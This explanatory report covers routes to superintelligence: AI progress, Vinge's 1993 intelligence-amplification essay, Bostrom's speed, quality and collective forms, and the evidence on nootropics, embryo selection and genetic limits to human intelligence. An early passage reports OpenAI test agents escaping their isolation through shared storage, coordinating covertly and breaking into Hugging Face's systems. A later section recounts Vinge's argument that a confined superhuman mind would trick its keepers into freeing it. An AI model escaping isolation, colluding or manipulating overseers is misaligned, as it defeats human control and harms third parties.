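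The same result shows how hard it is to apply DeepMind's baseline. AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, which a whole research field had not done in far more than ten years. However, far fewer than tens of thousands of people worked on the problem, and many computer scientists assumed the hypothesis was true and built on it instead of trying to refute it. AI therefore surpassed what people had actually achieved on this problem, but a huge, well-coordinated group like the one DeepMind imagines might also have refuted the hypothesis if it had tried.

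People disagree about whether AI has met even the lowest baseline, the median person, across the full range of cognitive tasks. Brockman thinks Astra might have done so. Genewein and colleagues cite all these mathematical results but don't consider current models general enough. They expect progress to remain uneven, with AI far ahead of people on some tasks and behind on others.

Coordination is one of the clearest weaknesses of AI agents. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which teams of agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of their tasks because they worked at cross purposes, lost information when handing over work, or checked results badly. In another 2025 study, adding more agents made performance 39 to 70 percent worse on tasks that required planning a series of steps.

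The problem persists, although those figures are old by the standards of AI. In September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that agents trained to work in teams readily end up working separately instead of dividing the labour. He attributed less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to single agents that can work on a problem for a long time. Imas and colleagues also point to steady or rising demand for experienced managers who can direct complex work across teams, which suggests that people still have an advantage in this kind of work.

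In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared storage area and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many of them based on false beliefs about how the test would be graded. About 700 of the agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Few human groups of that size could organise themselves so quickly, but the agents had settled on a mistaken belief and neglected their assigned work.

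## What did Vinge propose in 1993, and is the human route safer?

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, predicted that people would soon be able to create superhuman intelligence and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event the Singularity, because existing ideas about the world would stop working beyond it. When people talk about superhuman intelligence, he remarked, they usually imagine an AI project. He thought there were four ways to get there:

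- Computers might "wake up" and be superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks might do the same, together with the people who use them.
- Computers and their users might become so closely connected that the users could reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

In 1993, Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" (IA) for the routes through networks and interfaces, but not for biology, which got only one line in his list. His later usage varied. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) treated biological research as one way that IA might come about. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, listed networks separately from IA and remarked that, in this context, biological life "doesn't have legs". The 1993 meaning is the most useful here because selecting an embryo is a very different project from wiring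 a brain to a computer.

Vinge's 1993 essay quotes Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine but doesn't offer its own. In 2010, Vinge wrote of creatures "who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". This description is broader than "virtually all domains", but it doesn't require the creatures to surpass humans by any particular margin.

### Older versions of the idea

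The idea that people and computers might think better together predates Vinge. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) hoped that brains and computers would soon work as closely as a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other. He had tracked his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into a comparable form, then saw what they showed in a few seconds. He wanted computers to do this clerical work while people set the goals, asked the questions and judged the answers.

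Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary, because he thought machines would eventually do most thinking better without people. A study group on Air Force research had estimated that machines would not do much military problem-solving on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider said the 15 might be 10 or 500.

Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, credited the term "intelligence amplifier" to W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics. Engelbart had at first rejected the term because he wanted to help people apply the intelligence they already had, not make them more intelligent. He changed his mind when he decided that the amplified intelligence belonged to a system of a person and their tools, language, methods and training.

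To show how much a tool can matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. He wrote more slowly and less precisely, and if he hurried, he had to make the letters bigger. He suggested that if people had never had a better pencil, they would have kept fewer records and written down fewer long calculations and arguments, and society would have developed very differently.

Clynes and Kline (1960) coined the word "cyborg" in *Cyborgs and Space* for a person with built-in devices that regulate the body automatically, so that an astronaut could survive in space without constantly checking on things. For example, a capsule under the skin might release a drug whenever a sensor detected abnormal blood pressure. They wanted to leave the astronaut free to explore and think, but they did not propose to make anyone cleverer. The kind of cyborgization that matters for superintelligence,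 in which a person and a machine think as one system, owes more to Licklider.

### Why Vinge expected IA to be easier than AI

Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely a much easier route than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He argued that engineers could add to a mind that already works, instead of first figuring out what people really are and then building all of it in a machine.

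The second half of this argument has not held up well, because developers have built very capable AI systems by training them on huge amounts of data, without first working out how human minds function. The first half is also weaker than it sounds. A working brain is not necessarily easy to extend, as Vinge recognised when he discussed brain implants.

Vinge claimed that intelligence amplification (IA) had already advanced enough that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation, even one with no network connection, could "probably max any written intelligence test in existence". This is plausible, because a computer can easily store a string of digits, do arithmetic or look up a word. But written tests consist of questions that some unaided people can answer, and they don't cover skills such as negotiating or running a laboratory. The person and computer could therefore get full marks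 together and still be far short of a superintelligence.

His proposed projects were mostly practical:

- **Shared problem-solving.** Some programs look for the best solution by making small changes and keeping any that help, like a walker in fog who always goes uphill and may end up on a minor hill. Vinge wanted displays and controls that would let a person's intuition guide the search.
- **Chess teams.** Programs could already beat almost everyone, and he wanted some tournaments to admit teams of a person and a computer, as organisers later did. He hoped this would encourage research on IA in the way that computer entrants had encouraged research on AI.
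- **Portable access.** People should be able to use computers and networks without sitting at a desk. Of all his proposals, this is the one that has most obviously come true.
- **Better teamwork.** Software could help a group to stay focused and to use its members' expertise without their egos getting in the way. He warned that in politics, the same software would simply strengthen whoever made the rules.
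- **The internet.** He thought it was progressing faster than anything else on the list and might bring about the Singularity first.

He also discussed direct links to the brain. A slow link seemed feasible to him, because people learn flexibly and engineers might not have to choose the target neurons precisely. Even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick items from menus. At 5 bits per character, enough for 32 symbols, that rate gives 20 characters a second, several times faster than most people type.

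Connecting to the optic nerve might allow about 1 million bits per second, 10,000 times as much. But engineers would need to understand the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. The link would also take over a path the brain already uses for seeing. Adding a new path would be far harder, and Vinge did not think that pushing a grid of receivers into an adult brain would work. He proposed experiments on animal embryos, with the grid in place while the brain was still forming. In the long run, these might produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities".

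### How the forecast has fared

Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. He also said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based both predictions on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

The main uncertainty was how much computing a brain does. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. But a minority suspected that single neurons were far more powerful than generally believed, and that computers might be 10 billion times too weak. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and the Singularity might never happen. In 2010 he reported that hardware still seemed to be on track, and he kept his predicted dates for the Singularity.

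No person or machine had clearly become superintelligent by 2023, so the thirty-year forecast failed by the usual definitions. The wider forecast does not end for another four years. It may well prove right, given AI's recent results in mathematics and the forecasts of superintelligence as early as 2027.

Vinge was less successful at predicting the route. In an online debate with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he ranked the possibilities while admitting that it was foolish to bet. He thought the most likely was a very sudden change brought about by vast numbers of small networked devices. His second was that there would be no Singularity, because programmers would fail to manage the complexity of their software. IA tied for third with a merger of humanity and its machines into a kind of superorganism. He did not list a conventional AI project, yet most of the progress since then has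 come from AI models. IA has also advanced because people use these models as tools. A mathematician with a current model can do far more than one with a 1993 workstation, although the model increasingly does the thinking that Licklider wanted to leave to people.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge argued that nobody could safely confine a superhuman intellect, and in making the argument he distinguished two kinds. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. At that ratio, a prisoner could plan for five years while the masters lived through about two and a half minutes. Vinge argued that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free.

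The prisoner has an ordinary human mind that runs very fast, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve a better kind of mind, though he found it hard to say precisely what it would be like. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. Presumably it would not, though he added that it might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first.

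The example shows that speed can't make up for every missing ability, but not that a fast human mind would be equally limited. A dog can't write anything down, so it would gain little from extra centuries, but a person could use them to learn every science, keep notes and invent better tools, possibly including a better mind.

Bostrom adopted the distinction in 1998, calling the two kinds "weak" and "strong superintelligence" and using the same example of a dog's brain. His example of weak superintelligence was an upload, a copy of a human mind on a computer. If it ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it could do a year's thinking in under nine hours. He warned that the line between the two might not be clear-cut. That September, in the debate with Finney and colleagues, Vinge made the related point that uploads that were merely faster "would not become much greater within themselves",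 although they would seem superhuman to everyone else.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, its overall performance must vastly exceed that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. This requirement again excludes existing companies and research fields.

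Vinge's weak superhumanity corresponds to speed, and his strong superhumanity mostly to quality. His network route leads to a collective. Embryo selection would aim to improve the quality of each person's intelligence, but if millions of parents used it, it might also produce a stronger collective.

Each form suits different tasks. In the reading guide's example, someone who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately might be only slightly quicker than one. Bostrom thinks the differences matter less in the long run, because any of the three could eventually create the others. If so, even a fairly modest enhancement that made a person weakly superhuman could lead to something much stronger, with extreme consequences for better or worse.

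### Vinge's doubts about safety

Vinge had little faith in the usual ways of controlling a superhuman machine. He thought confinement would fail for the reason his story of the house suggests, and that strict built-in rules would make the machine less capable, so competitors would prefer versions without them. He had therefore hoped that IA would be clearly safer, since people would take part in the change. But when he looked back over his proposals, he was sure only that they deserved consideration and might provide more options.

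One worry was inequality, because intelligence amplification (IA) for individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge credited this point to an informal reviewer of the essay, but he made it as his own in a revised version, *Technological Singularity* (1993). The other worry was human nature. Over millions of years, people evolved to see competition as deadly. In the modern world it often isn't, because a firm that loses to a rival can copy the rival's methods or join the rival. A creature designed from scratch might lack these instincts and be much kinder than an enhanced human.

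In 2005 Vinge repeated this argument in the words of a friend, Mike Gannis, who said that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in their brains. Gannis added that if humans were going to turn themselves into gods, the only person he would trust to go first was himself. Vinge agreed, except about trusting Gannis to go first.

By then he also saw a stronger case for IA. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman intelligence emerges with little warning, perhaps in less than 100 hours. He preferred a "soft takeoff" lasting years, and IA might help researchers keep up with events as they approached the critical point. To reduce the danger from human aggression, he recommended encouraging public research and sharing the benefits as widely as possible. He favored public research because nobody could ban secret military work. Wide access would reduce the danger of an elite fairly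 well, but it would do less about aggression, because many enhanced rivals could be as violent as a few.

By 2010 his answer depended on how quickly extreme IA came. If it came abruptly, he didn't think it would be especially safe, because people are "naturally bloody-minded". But it could also come gradually, and then people might have time to adjust.

### Would an enhanced mind keep human motives?

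The orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt that a machine designed from scratch would be kinder, since it could lack human sympathy as well as human aggression. Bostrom thinks an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

A mind that starts out human already has human values, and Bostrom discusses this as one way to predict what a superintelligence will do. If engineers copied a human brain accurately onto a computer, the copy might inherit the person's motives and keep some of them even after enhancement made it superintelligent. He says this inference "requires caution", because the copying, the enhancement or simply running the copy could easily corrupt its goals.

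He is writing about uploads, but the argument applies at least as well to a living person. Someone who takes a drug to improve their memory doesn't have to survive being copied, and their friends could notice if their character changed. A child born from a selected embryo grows up among other people and learns from them in the normal way. The caveat applies too, especially to large changes. Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling a vastly greater mind could have with the person it once was.

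Inheriting human motives would make an enhanced person's mind more predictable, but not necessarily safe. Those motives would include love and a sense of fairness, but also the rivalry that worried Vinge, and many cruel rulers have had human motives. Still, people have long experience of living with human ambition and have developed laws, elections and courts to restrain it. They have no such experience with a machine whose only goal is to count sand. It is much less certain that those institutions would work against someone far cleverer than every judge and voter, so the advantage of human motives is greatest for modest enhancements.

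### The case for enhancing people first

Some people who fear AI now favor human enhancement, hoping that cleverer people could solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a leading advocate, spent seven years at MIRI before co-founding the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic engineering of embryos, eggs and sperm, according to Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025). In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he reports that Yudkowsky also regards enhancement as a main way to avoid extinction, provided that something delays AGI first.

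In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen hopes for many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, a level that only about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. He doesn't aim higher, because every further change to the process that creates people adds risk.

Benson-Tilsen begins with what philosophers call a reversal test: he asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. If it wouldn't, then either today's level of intelligence happens to be the safest, which would be a strange coincidence, or more intelligence would probably help. He admits that this isn't a proof. A critic could answer yes to his question, since people who weren't clever enough to build a superintelligence would face no danger from one.

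His stronger argument is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but cutting in a way that helps takes a lot of knowledge about the body. He thinks it is likewise much easier to build an AI that kills everyone than one that benefits them. People can't learn to build a beneficial AI by trial and error if the first serious mistake is fatal, so they would have to work out how in advance. Extra intelligence should therefore help those who want AI to go well more than it helps those who don't care.

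More brainpower doesn't always produce many more discoveries, though. In a discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose greatly. The estimate was unpublished, and other commenters thought the main cause was that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Benson-Tilsen could reply that hard problems need better minds as well as more of them.

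The obvious danger is that some of the enhanced people would work for AI companies. Benson-Tilsen takes this seriously, and wrote a sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, on how enhancement might increase the risk. He replies that smarter researchers would see sooner where their work was leading, just as someone who understands exponential growth worries sooner about a new epidemic. But the evidence suggests that a higher IQ offers little protection against myside bias, and AI researchers have strong reasons to want to believe that their work is safe. Benson-Tilsen accepts that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but he thinks they find this harder when a danger seems concrete and close.

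He also answers Vinge's fear of an elite. A few people who alone have a powerful technology can use it to escape everyone else's control, but widely available enhancement also strengthens the majority, including its ability to restrain people who behave dangerously. He states wide access from early on as a condition of this argument, not as a prediction.

Time is a more serious problem. A child born from a selected embryo in 2027 would turn 20 in 2047. In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in reproduction, is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he doesn't think anyone should be confident that it will. When a commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* objected that superintelligent AI would come much sooner than enhanced humans, he replied that there was a substantial chance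 of enough time, and that brain implants might in theory be much faster than genetics.

His case is weaker now that AI is improving so quickly, unless governments or companies halt its development. In *New cause area* he calls a pause the top priority, but argues that it can't last forever and people will eventually need another solution. He roughly guesses that having enhanced humans in 40 years instead of 50 would lower the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. Vinge would have doubted that a pause was achievable, because he thought that even if every government were terrified of superhuman intelligence, the military and economic advantages would keep the research going, and a ban would only ensure that someone else developed it first.

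## How far could drugs and embryo selection raise human intelligence?

Existing drugs do little for healthy people's thinking, and choosing among ten embryos would probably raise a child's IQ by two to seven points. More radical genetic methods might one day produce people cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. They are not yet safe to use in humans, and the best-known estimate of how much they could raise intelligence depends on a model that nobody can test at such extremes.

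### Drugs for healthy people

Two of the most studied nootropics are stimulants that doctors prescribe for other reasons. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil treats narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people very sleepy during the day.

Methylphenidate seems to help memory most. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many trials) that found some benefit for memory but no significant improvement in attention or in executive function, the ability to plan and control one's thinking. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites an effect of 1.4 standard deviations from the same research group. An effect that large on general intelligence would add 21 IQ points. But *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that methylphenidate and amphetamine help learning mainly when people have to recall or recognise material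 after a delay. A student who remembers more of a textbook the next day is not necessarily better at solving unfamiliar problems.

Some trials find no benefit. In *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, the drug made no difference to scores on a wide range of tests, although the participants felt better after taking it. Many of them already had nearly perfect scores on the attention tests, so the trial could easily have missed a small improvement.

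The evidence on modafinil is also mixed. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* describes a meta-analysis that found gains in a few areas, including working memory and planning, but also a more recent review that concluded the drug does not improve thinking. An older review found that modafinil improved attention even in well-rested people, but did much more for memory and executive function in sleep-deprived people. Much of its benefit may therefore come from restoring abilities that tired people have temporarily lost. *Pills or Push-Ups?* compares caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil with sleep, exercise and computer training, and concludes that the drugs are no more effective.

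Most of these trials used simple tests. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023), an experiment published in *Science Advances*, used a harder task, filling a knapsack with the most valuable set of items it could carry. Suppose the knapsack holds 10 kg, and the items are a 6 kg radio worth £660 and two 5 kg cameras worth £500 each. The radio is worth the most per kilogram, but anyone who packs it first can't add a camera and ends up with £660 instead of £1,000. With more items, there are too many combinations to try, so people need a systematic approach.

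Forty people aged 18 to 35 attempted these puzzles in four sessions, at least a week apart. They took methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine (another stimulant) or a placebo, a different one each time, without knowing which. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine clearly made people try harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo.

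Despite the extra effort, the drugs made no significant difference to how often people found the best solution, which was about half the time. The average value of their knapsacks fell slightly with the drugs. On all three drugs, each move of an item in or out of the knapsack gained less value than with the placebo, apparently because people chose more randomly.

The drugs also tended to reverse the ranking, with people whose moves were better than average on the placebo falling below average on the drugs and weaker performers rising above it. This was a small experiment with single, fairly high doses, so it is weak evidence about regular use. But a superintelligence has to surpass the best human thinkers, and the people who were already good at the task benefited least from these drugs.

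### Why evolution makes a smart pill unlikely

*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) suggests asking of any proposed enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" For example, genes influence how much dopamine the brain releases. If slightly more dopamine made people much cleverer without any drawback, genes that increase it would probably have spread already. A drug that has this effect therefore probably has a drawback.

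*What is Algernon's Law?* quotes a similar claim by Yudkowsky: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The independent researcher Gwern Branwen calls this the "Algernon Argument", after a story by Daniel Keyes in which an operation makes a laboratory mouse named Algernon brilliant for only a short time. The claim allows for enhancements that are small or complicated, or whose disadvantages no longer matter.

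Bostrom and colleagues describe three kinds of exception:

- **Trade-offs have changed.** The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy. A hungrier brain could have been fatal when food was scarce, but many people today would gladly burn more calories in order to think better. Birth also used to limit the size of a baby's head, and caesarean sections have partly removed that limit.
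- **Evolution lacked the tools.** Evolution can't start from a goal and work backwards, or use modern materials and techniques. Even a much worse engineer can sometimes do better with the right tool.
- **People want different things.** Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving descendants. A drug that improved someone's mathematics but reduced their interest in having children would be an evolutionary disadvantage, but a mathematician might be happy to take it.

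Caffeine and modafinil don't clearly fit any of these exceptions. They reduce sleep, which does more than save energy, and scientists don't fully understand its other functions. Bostrom and colleagues therefore advise caution.

*The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement*, a forum post, finds the argument weak and points to the success of coffee and iodine supplements. Iodine is a weak counterexample because it helps people whose diets contain too little of it. Bostrom and colleagues define enhancement as improvement beyond the normal healthy range, so correcting a deficiency doesn't count. Coffee is a better counterexample, but its effect is modest. The evolutionary argument makes a powerful and harmless smart pill unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

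This objection is weaker against genetic selection. Some people are already far cleverer than average, partly because of the mix of genes they happened to inherit, and show no obvious harm to their health. Evolution cannot gather helpful variants from millions of people into one person, because sexual reproduction reshuffles them in every generation.

### How embryo selection works

Embryo selection doesn't improve anyone's brain. It changes which of a couple's possible children they have. The process has four steps:

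1. Doctors collect eggs and fertilise them in a laboratory, as in ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF).
2. They take a few cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads the DNA.
3. A computer calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, which is a prediction based on a very large number of genetic variants with tiny effects. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of large numbers of people.
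4. Doctors transfer the embryo with the highest score to the womb. If it fails to develop, they try the next.

The average gain over choosing an embryo at random depends on two numbers. One is how far the best of n embryos is likely to stand out. If someone draws n random numbers from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the largest will on average be 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand. The other is the spread (standard deviation) of predicted IQ among sibling embryos:

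expected gain = average largest of n draws × spread of predicted IQ

*Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumes a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos. Selecting the best of two would then gain about 4 points (0.56 × 7.5), the best of ten 11.5, and the best of a thousand 24. Each additional embryo adds less, so going from two to ten adds more than 7 points, but reaching 24 takes another 990 embryos.

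For current DNA tests, 7.5 is optimistic. *Choose the best of your virtual children*, a blog post that discusses these figures, calls it conservative because siblings' IQs typically have a spread of 7 to 11 points. But that spread includes differences caused by illness, schooling, luck and genetic effects that the tests miss, and embryo selection can use only the differences that they predict.

### What current predictors could achieve

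A polygenic score can predict differences in intelligence well across the general population but poorly between siblings. If some variants are more common in rich families, whose children also have better schools, the score will pick up some of the effect of the schools. That doesn't help parents choose between two embryos that would grow up in the same home. The relevant figure is the within-family coefficient, which is the difference in intelligence, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in the score between siblings.

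Siblings' scores also vary less than strangers'. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an online essay, explains that the genetic variance between siblings is half that of the population. Halving the variance multiplies the standard deviation by about 0.71, so the spread of predicted IQ among embryos is roughly the coefficient × 0.71 × 15. For example, a coefficient of 0.15 gives a spread of 1.6 points.

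*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence, cognitive abilities* provides an independent estimate of how well a genetic score predicts differences in intelligence between siblings. The study used data on British fraternal twins, with about 1,000 pairs in the analyses of general intelligence, and a score based on research published in 2018. Within twin pairs, the coefficient was 0.12 in childhood and 0.15 at about age 25, which is half to three fifths of the figures for unrelated people. For height, most of the score's predictive power remained when the researchers compared twins.

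Researchers at a company that sells its own genetic score claim much better results. They compared 4,642 pairs of siblings and found a within-family coefficient of 0.36 for performance on a 13-question reasoning test. Such a short test measures intelligence imprecisely, and correcting for this and adding a second sample raised the coefficient to 0.45. The correction is reasonable, since parents presumably care more about a child's ability than about one test result. But the company keeps its exact method secret, so nobody else can verify the score's accuracy.

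The table applies the formula to these estimates. The "ceiling" comes from the online essay, which takes 14 percent of the variation in IQ as the most that such scores could ever predict within families.

| Accuracy of the score | Spread of predicted IQ | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 7.5 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 24.3 |
| Independent twin study, age 25 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
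| Company claim, uncorrected | 3.8 | 2.1 | 5.8 | 12.2 |
| Company claim, corrected for test error | 4.8 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 15.4 |
| Essay's ceiling | 4.0 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 12.9 |

The company's uncorrected result is very close to the ceiling. If both figures are right, the company already captures nearly everything this kind of score can detect, which would be remarkable and is a reason to want independent checks. But the ceiling may be too low, because noisy tests would have reduced it in the same way. Either way, the gain from ten embryos is less than 8 points, which is how much one person's IQ results typically differ when they take the test twice in a month, according to the essay.

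Most couples would gain less than the table suggests. According to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis on Branwen's website, IVF patients typically have about five embryos, and the best one may not survive storage or may fail to implant. With the best genetic score available in 2016, the analysis estimated a gain of about 3 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. That estimate fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points when the analysis modelled these losses in two groups of real patients.

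The gain also depends on ancestry, because most of the underlying data come from people of European descent. The company found that its score was about 66 percent as effective for African Americans as for European Americans, and 59 percent as effective for East Asian Americans, though the East Asian figure comes from only 136 people. If the same drops applied within families, the corrected gain of 7.3 points would shrink to 4.8 for African Americans and 4.3 for East Asian Americans.

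Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told Michigan Public (2026) that polygenic scores for embryos are "not yet ready for prime time", especially for complicated traits like IQ. She also worries that parents might unknowingly choose an embryo with a high risk of a disease the test misses. The company's data are somewhat reassuring, since they mostly link higher intelligence scores with slightly better health, but they cover only certain conditions.

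Even on Shulman and Bostrom's most favourable figure, embryo selection would not produce a superintelligence. If two parents of average intelligence chose the best of a thousand embryos, their child would have an expected IQ of about 124, which roughly one person in 20 already exceeds. Shulman and Bostrom thought embryo selection alone could make a significant difference within 50 years, but probably not a drastic one.

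### Repeating the selection, or editing the genes

Doctors can't safely collect a thousand eggs from one woman. In vitro gametogenesis would avoid this limit by turning ordinary cells, such as skin cells, into eggs or sperm. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, an embryo-testing company, calls the technique a priority. But by the formula above, selecting from a thousand embryos gives only about twice the gain of selecting from ten.

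Repeating the selection would be far more powerful. Scientists would choose the embryos with the best scores, turn their stem cells into new eggs and sperm, combine these to make more embryos, and start again. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, Carl Shulman first described this method in its current form in 2009. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that the eggs and sperm might mature within six months, so scientists could fit many generations into a few years.

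If each round added the 11.5 points that Shulman and Bostrom's assumption gives for choosing the best of ten embryos, ten rounds would add 115 points in about five years. With the spread of 1.6 from the independent twin study, ten rounds would add about 24 points. The real gains would be smaller in both cases because each round uses up some of the genetic variation that selection needs. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, says he thought genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who had ever lived.

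The main obstacle is that nobody can reliably make human eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Scientists would also have to keep the cells healthy through many rounds. Crossing close relatives would also bring harmful variants together. To avoid this, scientists would need to use many donors or give up some of the gain in intelligence to remove those variants. The resulting children might be only distantly related to the parents who raised them. Branwen guesses on his site that the process would cost between $1 million and $100 million, so a company might sell the same improved embryos to many families.

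Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, so in theory its effect would not depend on the number of embryos. But it requires knowing which variants affect intelligence. A polygenic score does not require this, because a variant with no effect, which would be useless to edit, can still predict intelligence well if people usually inherit it together with a variant that does affect it.

Each edit would also add very little. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) very roughly estimates that two people who are one standard deviation (15 IQ points) apart in intelligence differ by about 40 relevant variants. On that estimate, a gain of 15 points would take about 40 successful edits, each adding less than half a point. Current methods can make only a few different edits in an embryo, and each one risks damaging DNA elsewhere. Anomaly says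 that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away".

With all these methods, researchers would also have to wait for children to grow up. A laboratory might complete a round of iterated selection in six months, but it would take about 20 years to find out how the resulting people think and whether they are healthy. If scientists wanted to check each major step before taking the next, three steps would take about 60 years. They could go faster by trusting the scores, but then they would learn whether the scores still worked only from how the first children turned out.

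### How intelligent could a human genome make someone?

Hsu argues that the right combination of existing human genetic variants could produce someone far more intelligent than anyone in history. Several Nobel Prize winners considered the mathematician John von Neumann the quickest thinker they had ever met, and Hsu believes that some possible genomes would put a person as far above von Neumann as he was above an ordinary human.

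His calculation assumes that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence, each by the same small amount. If their effects are independent and add up, one standard deviation corresponds to about the square root of 10,000, or 100 extra favourable variants. If von Neumann was six standard deviations above average, he had about 600 more favourable variants than a typical person. Someone with all 10,000 would be about 100 standard deviations above average, which would be an IQ of about 1,600.

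Hsu's figure of 100 standard deviations is too high even if his other assumptions are right. He simplifies by ignoring how common each variant is, but elsewhere in the paper he suggests that most unfavourable variants are fairly rare. In his example, an average person has 1,000 unfavourable variants out of 10,000, and someone three standard deviations above average has 900, so each standard deviation corresponds to about 33 variants. Removing all 1,000 would raise an average person's IQ by about 30 standard deviations, to about 550.

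Both results depend on the additive assumption, which is that each variant has the same effect whatever other variants a person has. Hsu gives several reasons to believe this is roughly true of the differences between people:

- The more genes two people share, the more similar their IQs are. He cites correlations of 0.82 for identical twins who grew up together, 0.47 for ordinary siblings and 0.05 for unrelated children in the same home.
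- Natural selection acts mostly on additive effects, because reproduction breaks up combinations of variants that only work together.
- Cattle breeders successfully predict milk production with additive models.

Hsu says the family evidence suggests but doesn't prove that non-additive effects are small. One commenter on *SRG 4* argued that a variant's effect depends on which others are present, and another replied that additive effects explain most of the inherited variation. Both could be right, because variants might interact strongly and still look additive in a population, as Hsu points out. If each unfavourable variant is rare, few people have any particular pair of them, so the effect of their interaction hardly shows up in the data.

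That makes it risky to extrapolate. In Hsu's example, nearly everyone has between 900 and 1,100 unfavourable variants, and even someone at von Neumann's level would have about 800. Researchers can check whether intelligence rises in a straight line as the number falls within that range, but they can't check what happens near zero because nobody has so few. Removing the last 100 might help far less than removing the first 100, perhaps because something else, such as the brain's energy supply, had become the limit.

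The same calculation can go badly wrong for height. Hsu estimates that roughly 10,000 variants affect height too, and its standard deviation among men is about 7 cm. By the same reasoning, a man with every height-increasing variant would be 100 standard deviations, or 7 metres, taller than average. Using 30 standard deviations instead, he would be about 2 metres taller. Bones, hearts and joints would presumably fail long before a man grew 7 extra metres, and probably before he grew 2.

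Hsu's best reply is that plant and animal breeders have gone far beyond the original range. After more than 100 generations of selection, a maize strain bred for high oil content and one bred for low oil content differed by 32 times the original standard deviation. Farm chickens lay almost one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild chickens. These cases refute the idea that a species can't go far beyond its best natural specimens.

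But breeders tested each generation in the field and didn't breed from failures, whereas someone designing an ideal human genome would have to rely on predictions. A hen needs about a day to form an egg, so further selection can't produce a hen that lays ten a day, even if an additive model predicts one. Intelligence may have similar limits, and nobody knows where they would be.

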